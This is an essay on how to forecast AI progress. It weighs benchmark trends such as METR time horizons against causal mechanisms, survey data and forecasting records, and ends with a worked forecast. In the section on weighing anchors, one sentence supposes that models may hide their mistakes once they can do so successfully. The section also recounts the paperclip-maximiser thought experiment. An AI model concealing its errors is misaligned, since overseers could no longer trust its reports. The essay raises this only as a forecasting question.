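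The original scenario looks less accurate when compared with data from real work. Naam calculated that its time horizons, at an 80% success rate, were 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. Either gap is nearly seven doublings, which is probably too large for impossible tasks in the data to explain.

### The long timelines of spring 2026

Despite these surprises, many experts still expected general AI to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when panellists, surveyed in April and May, expected most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The AI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

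The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. Because these dates are conditional, someone who held both of the expert views would give only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and their overall median would be later.

Nobody can score those dates yet, but the same panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as the long-run trend. But they gave only even odds of reaching eight hours by the end of 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take more than three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling about every 20 months over that period.

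So the panel extended the trend for a few months and then expected it to slow sharply. Medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other, though, and some panellists may have doubted that METR could keep measuring. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a horizon of three hours and six minutes, close to what the panel expected for December.

Such errors are weak grounds for dismissing the 2050 date. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. A forecaster who is wrong about next year's benchmark may also still be right that some occupations contain work that no benchmark covers.

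### Two trends in forecasting skill

AI's skill at forecasting provides a rare test of trend extrapolation alone. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, the Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight line through scores on its benchmark, ForecastBench. In October 2025 the line implied that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had likely done so on the benchmark, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

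The forecast was a few months late but well within its interval, which was likely because the interval spanned two years. The comparison also relies on superforecasters' predictions from 2024, which the institute adjusted statistically for newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this and adds that AI hasn't matched the company's superforecasters in a small sample of its client work. Good Judgment sells those superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but its objection to the old human baseline is sound.

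Metaculus compares AI forecasts with fresh human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the best AI team's score against a team of professionals, where 0 is a tie. The score fell from −8.9 in late 2024 to −17.7 and then −20.0 in the first half of 2025. Anyone who extended that trend would have predicted a widening gap, but the score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, too close to a tie to say who was better. The questions and teams change between rounds, so part of the earlier decline may have been noise.

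### Too slow more often than too fast

In these records, errors came more often from expecting progress to slow than from trusting a trend to continue. The tournament's spending forecasts, the panel's time horizons and Todd's halfway numbers were all based on some slowing. Forecasts in the 2021 contest also tended to underestimate progress, but without the forecasters' reasons, we cannot tell whether they expected a slowdown or just had no trend to follow.

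Trusting a trend also caused errors, but mostly because growth was faster than the trend. This happened with the revenue forecasts for 2025. It also happened with Ajeya Cotra's time-horizon forecast for 2026, which she revisited on Planned Obsolescence because it looked too low to her within two months. The SWE-bench forecasts are an exception, because some respondents expected the score to keep climbing the steep part of an S-curve.

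Mechanistic forecasts have been both too slow and too fast. Biological anchors gave a date about twenty years too late, while AI 2027 was too fast on most measures. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought it plausible that the rapid growth of reinforcement learning would bring 50% time horizons to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February. ryan_greenblatt had identified a real cause of progress but overestimated how quickly it would work.

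These comparisons cover only about five years, during which AI progress sped up. Forecasters who expected a slowdown would have done better in a period when money or chips ran short.

### What the scores leave out

A long list of surprises may contain only a few independent ones. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, making their forecasts look absurd. But better language models raise scores on all four tests at once. If the outcomes always happened together, all four would be only as surprising as the least likely one, the Olympiad result, at 2.3% or about 1 in 43. The actual joint probability is somewhere between these figures, so the tournament is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence than four separate mistakes would be.

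How accurate past forecasts look also depends on which ones are chosen. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes several that were too optimistic. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The sceptic Gary Marcus can look good or bad depending on which of his predictions is picked. He correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made about AI. But according to Todd, he also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast about AI's coming progress in mathematics. That forecast, by the former head of Google, Eric Schmidt, turned out to be broadly right.

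Marking forecasts as true or false also hides how far off they were. McLau's forecast was false, but an AI system solved such a problem less than nine months after the deadline, while the researchers' median of 2054 was off by 28 years. The exact rules can matter as much as the timing. Soon after Steinhardt's second set of forecasts closed, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. That score wouldn't have counted even if it had come earlier, because the rules excluded calculators.

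Contest organisers can score only the questions they thought to ask, and they mostly asked about existing benchmarks. None of the four benchmarks in the 2021 contest measured whether a model could hold a useful conversation with an ordinary person. Even a perfect forecast of all four scores would not have prepared a reader for ChatGPT, which made that ability famous fifteen months later.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by describing an ability in words. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked ten such forecasts five months before they were due. One of her lower bars was solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, which AI had easily passed, with several systems getting perfect scores. AI had not met a higher bar, turning a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as one of her favourites. No benchmark measures that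 ability, and deciding whether a model has it depends partly on Cotra's taste in games.

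## How to weigh trends against mechanisms

A forecaster who combines a trend with an argument about causes has to decide how much weight to give each. Steinhardt suggested a way to do this in January 2022, soon after "More Is Different".

### Anchors and their weights

The most obvious anchor, or reference class to start from, is current AI systems, and trend extrapolation relies on it almost entirely. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, accepts it as a good start but adds others, because it misses emergent abilities:

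- Humans. A forecaster can list things that people do well and AI does badly, and expect AI to learn them eventually. In 2022 the list might have included using a computer, or keeping to a plan for weeks. It gives no dates, and it tempts people to assume that AI will resemble humans in other ways too.
- Ideal optimisers. Here the forecaster asks what a perfect optimiser would do. The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI that someone asks to make paperclips and that turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.
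- Complex systems, such as brains, companies, economies and ecosystems. The idea of emergence comes from the study of these systems, and Steinhardt thought most people in AI overlooked them.

The ideal optimiser is one of many thought experiments. In another, Steinhardt supposes that an AI agent learns mostly on the job, from what it reads and experiences, instead of in training. Training would then shape its behaviour less, and whatever drives it already had would matter more. This change could come quickly, because models learn much faster from context than in training, and a curve fitted to earlier models would not predict it.

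Steinhardt also thinks thought experiments often identify an important problem but get the details wrong. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, while Steinhardt expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. Later ones gave AI neatly separate "goals", which may not correspond to anything in a real network. The ideal optimiser leaves out most of what researchers know about neural networks, for example that they tend to generalise in natural ways. Steinhardt thinks people who rely on the ideal optimiser are too pessimistic as a result.

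Steinhardt gave current systems a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2. Six narrower anchors, including evolution and the economy, share another 1.7 points. Humans get only 0.3 because they are a single example and Steinhardt thinks people already rely on it without noticing. One reader objected that, by comparing AI with the brain, people had correctly predicted the success of neural networks and their need for long training.

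Current systems get high weight partly because findings can carry over well to very different cases. In biology, researchers known as the phage group studied viruses that attack bacteria, although some colleagues thought these viruses too simple to be informative. Their work led to discoveries that also applied to complex organisms. But the researchers already knew a good deal about those organisms. One reader pointed out that aliens who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two.

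### Mixing the forecasts

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that some new ability will appear within three years. Current systems suggest 10%, complex systems 40% and thought experiments 30%. With Steinhardt's three main weights, the combined forecast is

(4 × 10% + 3 × 40% + 2 × 30%) / 9 ≈ 24%

Steinhardt wrote that many people implicitly rely only on current systems and thought experiments, giving one five times as much weight as the other, and that this is not defensible in either direction. Giving thought experiments twice as much weight as current systems would be defensible, though.

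| Current systems | Complex systems | Thought experiments | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 24% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 27% |

Leaving out complex systems lowers the forecast from 24% to 17%, which is most of the drop to 13%. This is a problem because there is no standard way to get a probability from "complex systems". A forecaster can point out that economies and ecosystems often change abruptly, but the 40% is still a guess.

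The averaging method also matters, especially for new abilities. Some forecasters average the log-odds instead of the probabilities, which in this example gives 21%, close to the ordinary average of 24%. But if the ability has never appeared and the flat trend implies 0.1% instead of 10%, the ordinary average is 20% and the log-odds average is 3%, because one extreme estimate can nearly cancel out the others. The ordinary average is safer here, since many abilities had flat trend lines at zero until they appeared, so a flat line doesn't justify that much confidence.

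A reader of Steinhardt's post objected that general weights mean little without a specific question, because future AI will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. The reader added that choosing a number in the abstract might even make people worse at answering factual questions, because they would become loyal to a side. Steinhardt agreed that concrete questions are better, but replied that people also disagree in the abstract, usually without saying so, and that giving numbers makes the disagreement explicit.

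The objection is mostly right. Current systems deserve nearly all the weight in a forecast of next year's score on an unsaturated benchmark. But past behaviour is a poor guide to whether models will hide their mistakes once they can do so successfully, and a thought experiment about rewards is more useful there. Steinhardt's ratio is a reasonable check on people who ignore one kind of evidence altogether, but it can't replace examining the particular forecast.

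### Whether to expect the curve to bend

People often argue against extending a trend because every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts this but argues that forecasters can't infer much from it about when the bend will come. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for growth in solar power, but both trends continued.

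Alexander's main example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that the curve had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. On a curve of this type, the value at the steepest point is half the ceiling. The best horizons were about one hour in February 2025 and 2 hours and 17 minutes in August, so the ceiling would be between two and five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but that explains only part of the difference.

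The S-curve had fitted the old data with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues calculated these errors from the horizons themselves, while METR fits its line to their logarithms. A 20% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes therefore counts over a thousand times as much as a 20% error on GPT-4's four minutes. As a result, the S-curve mostly describes the last few models, which are too few to locate a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are. Alexander is therefore a little unfair to treat their curve as a failed prediction.

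They also proposed a mechanism in which the time horizon is the product of the base model's ability and the boost from training it to reason. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimated that the base model's curve was steepest in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would be steepest in June 2026. Because the factors multiply, a new technology can keep total growth going while an old one levels off. A smooth exponential may therefore be a chain of S-curves that continues only as long as people keep finding new technologies.

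Alexander describes the airspeed record similarly. Propellers gave way to jets, each type improved until it reached its limits, and the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. An engineer and an economist might have predicted that, but nobody could have predicted it from the curve alone. For AI, METR's November 2026 update showed no slowdown after June, though a few months of data on a new set of tasks are a weak test of the model.

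Alexander thinks understanding the process is the best way to predict a bend. For people who don't understand it, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend has lasted t years, the probability that it changes within the next s years is

s / (t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. The chance of a change was 2/9, or 22%, within two years and 50% within seven.

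The rule's estimate depends on when the trend began. Growth in time horizons sped up around 2024. If the faster trend counts as a new one, it was about two years old, and the rule gave a 50% chance of a change within the next two years. That 50% includes the chance of acceleration as well as of a plateau.

*all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the opposite view, that a model with a bend is better because the bend is certain to come. Forecasters should at least state where they expect the ceiling and midpoint, or say that both are too far away to matter. The usual reply is that S-curves are very hard to fit before the bend, so a forecaster who includes a bend will often get its timing badly wrong.

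Forecasters should include a bend in a trend line when they know the measure has a ceiling. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so a rising straight line through them is certain to fail eventually. Time horizons have no known ceiling, so assuming a bend adds a number that nobody has measured. For them, it's better to extend the trend for a short period and state the chance that it breaks.

Revenue is an intermediate case. A critic of extrapolation points out that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Three more years at that rate would take it to $9 trillion, and another three to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the output of the world economy today. Under Lindy's law, the trend has an even chance of lasting the first three years, which is far too high given the size of the world economy. The same critic compares using the rule to driving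 100 metres towards a wall that is now 10 metres away and expecting to drive another 100.

The critic's conclusion that extending a trend without a causal explanation isn't empirical is too strong for short forecasts. Time horizons grew from about an hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, and a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have done much better than one who waited for a full explanation. But the criticism gets stronger as the forecast gets longer, because the unknown cause has more time to change. Alexander also puts understanding first. He and the critic disagree mainly about what to assume without it, and the forecasting record supports Alexander on this point, because forecasters erred more often by expecting a slowdown than by trusting a trend.

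### What each method misses

Forecasters can also draw on surveys, markets and investment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main methods. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.

| Method | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Expert surveys | How much the answers depend on the wording; experts have no track record on general AI |
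| Forecasting platforms and markets | Anything too vague to settle with a clear rule |
| Models based on compute | Unpublished improvements in algorithms; whether enough compute really produces the ability |
| Trend extrapolation | Breakthroughs and plateaus; whether the measure still tracks the ability |
| Investment by technology companies | Whether companies expect a breakthrough or only fear falling behind |

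Wording strongly affects survey answers. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Experts also disagree even when the question is clear. In 2025, a quarter of one panel gave AI about an 81% chance or higher of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it about 30% or less. AI solved one of these problems in September 2026.

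Forecasting platforms react faster. The median date for general AI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But a platform needs a rule people can check for deciding when the event has happened, and such a rule usually describes something narrower and easier than what they care about. The platform's date is then too early for the broader target. Benchmarks have the same problem, but here the proxy is the wording of a question.

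Sarma and colleagues rate growth in compute, investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust signals. They rate specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as the least robust. The ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. This matters for compute, whose growth is easy to measure. Algorithms have recently contributed more to progress than compute has, so a forecaster can be right about compute and still miss much of the change in ability.

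The shift towards earlier dates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because experts, platform users and modellers all reacted to the same new AI systems, and many of them read each other's work. The review warns that shared social networks can lead to shared errors, and averaging five methods won't remove an error that all five have in common.

Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The chip industry then used it for planning, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their rivals to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". When companies plan around a trend, their planning can cause it to continue, as long as they can still afford it and the physics allows it.

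### Five questions about a forecast

The evidence in earlier sections suggests five questions for deciding whether a particular forecast should rest more on a trend or on a mechanism.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone already measure the ability above zero? | More weight on the trend | More weight on mechanisms and indirect measurements |
| Are developers optimising the proxy? | More weight on evidence closer to the target | The proxy's trend keeps its weight |
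| Is the forecast within the range already observed? | More weight on the trend | Less weight on the trend, and a wider forecast |
| Are the drivers stable? | More weight on the trend | Forecast each driver separately |
| Has the mechanism passed a test? | More weight on the mechanism | Use it for scenarios, with a small weight |

The first question resembles Erdil's distinction between tasks AI can do at least minimally and tasks it can't do at all. But a score of zero can hide progress, so a forecaster should try finer scoring, more questions, fine-tuning and hints before abandoning the trend.

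If the answer to the second question is yes, the target will usually arrive later than the proxy suggests, because scores rise faster than real ability. But faulty problems can also hold scores down, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The safest response is to find a measure that nobody has trained for, even if it covers fewer models.

The observed range in the third question covers the kind of model as well as the score. A forecast of a slightly higher score can fall outside that range if the new model can search its memory for the answer or recognise the test. The fourth question, about stable drivers, matters more for long forecasts than for short ones, because compute, training methods and research staff rarely all change within a few months.

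The last question is whether a mechanism has predicted something that people didn't already know. Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking correctly predicted that a network could go back to memorising. Forecasters began to rely on biological anchors before it had passed a test of this kind. A theory that predicts "new abilities" without naming any can't fail a test, so it deserves little weight.

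Sometimes neither the trend nor the mechanism deserves much weight, because the ability has never appeared and the only proposed mechanism is plausible but untested. The right forecast then covers a wide range of outcomes, since a bad trend is not evidence for the mechanism.

### One forecast from start to finish

A forecaster in late November 2026 might be asked whether, by the end of 2027, an AI agent will be able to complete at least half of the month-long software projects that companies ordinarily give to an engineer. A month is about 160 working hours, and the deadline is 13 months away. The forecaster has three main sources of evidence.

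METR put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours, so 160 hours is two doublings away. If the trend continues at 4.3 months per doubling, 13 months is enough time for three. Both the starting point and the growth rate are uncertain. If the error in the starting point is as large as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, and the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 to 7 months, the chance of reaching 160 hours within 13 months is about 80%.

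The second is the record on real work. On tasks from OpenAI employees, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes. If success falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is ten times as long, or 2.7 hours. That is almost six doublings short of 160 hours, which would take 21 months even at the fast rate of 3.6 months per doubling. If 15% of the employees' tasks were impossible, the true horizon could be ten times longer. It would then reach 160 hours in about nine months at the fast rate, or 18 months at seven months per doubling. The forecast comes true only if impossible tasks explain much of the low figure and real work also improves about as fast as test scores do. The gap between real work and test scores has been growing, which makes the second condition less likely. A 25% chance that the forecast comes true seems reasonable.

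The third is Cotra's argument that long projects split into shorter ones, which an agent can check and retry separately. If that works outside projects with precise specifications, the ability could arrive soon. Suppose the forecaster puts this at 60%, which is a judgement rather than a calculation.

With starting weights of 4 for the test trend, 3 for real work and 3 for the mechanism, the combined forecast is 58%. The forecaster then uses the five questions to adjust the weights.

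The ability is measurable because an agent with a 40-hour horizon and the slope from Opus 4.6 should succeed on about 30% of 160-hour test tasks, which is well above zero. Two points therefore move from the mechanism to the test trend.

Developers are optimising the proxy, at least indirectly, because they train models on software tasks that a program can check, and METR mostly uses tasks of the same kind.

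**Is the forecast within the observed range?** It barely is, because METR has added longer tasks but most of its human times are now estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, but the data they used included no task longer than 30 hours. If difficulty rose twice as steeply between 40 and 160 hours, the two doublings would take as long as four at the 4.3-month rate, about 17 months, and miss the deadline. If it flattened out again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, they would take much less time. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking how human time relates to difficulty whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks. Until someone does this for the new suite, one point moves from the test trend to the mechanism.

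The trend's drivers are stable enough for 13 months. The trend may slow if reinforcement learning runs short of easy gains, or speed up as AI does more of the AI research. By Lindy's law, a trend that is almost three years old has about a 27% chance of changing, in either direction, over those 13 months. The 80% already allows for a wide range of growth rates, so the weights stay the same.

The mechanism has only partly passed a test. Agents have done well on long projects with very precise specifications. Ordinary company projects are vaguer, and it's harder to tell whether each piece is right, so one point moves from the mechanism to real work.

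| After the question about | Test trend (80%) | Real work (25%) | Mechanism (60%) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4 | 3 | 3 | 58% |
| Measurability | 6 | 3 | 1 | 62% |
| Optimisation | 3 | 6 | 1 | 45% |
| Range | 2 | 6 | 2 | 43% |
| Drivers | 2 | 6 | 2 | 43% |
| Testing | 2 | 7 | 1 | 40% |

The final forecast is about 40%, half of what the test trend alone would give. The size of each shift is a judgement, and another forecaster might end with weights of 3, 5 and 2, which give 49%. But the 25% estimate for real work matters more than any single shift. If it were 50%, the forecast would rise to 57% with the final weights unchanged. Better data on what agents do inside companies would therefore improve this forecast more than refining the weights.

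The forecast also depends on the question. If the question were only whether METR will report a horizon of 160 hours by the end of 2027, the forecast would be about the test score itself. Training on similar tasks would then be a reason to expect a higher score, and the real-work figures would hardly matter. The forecast would stay close to 80%.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should prompt a reassessment. The most useful one here would be a rise in the real-work horizon at OpenAI from 16 minutes to an hour by June 2027. That would be almost two doublings in about half a year, roughly as fast as test scores have grown recently, and the forecaster should then raise the 25% considerably. If the horizon is still below 20 minutes in June, the forecaster should lower the 25%, even if METR's line has kept rising on schedule.
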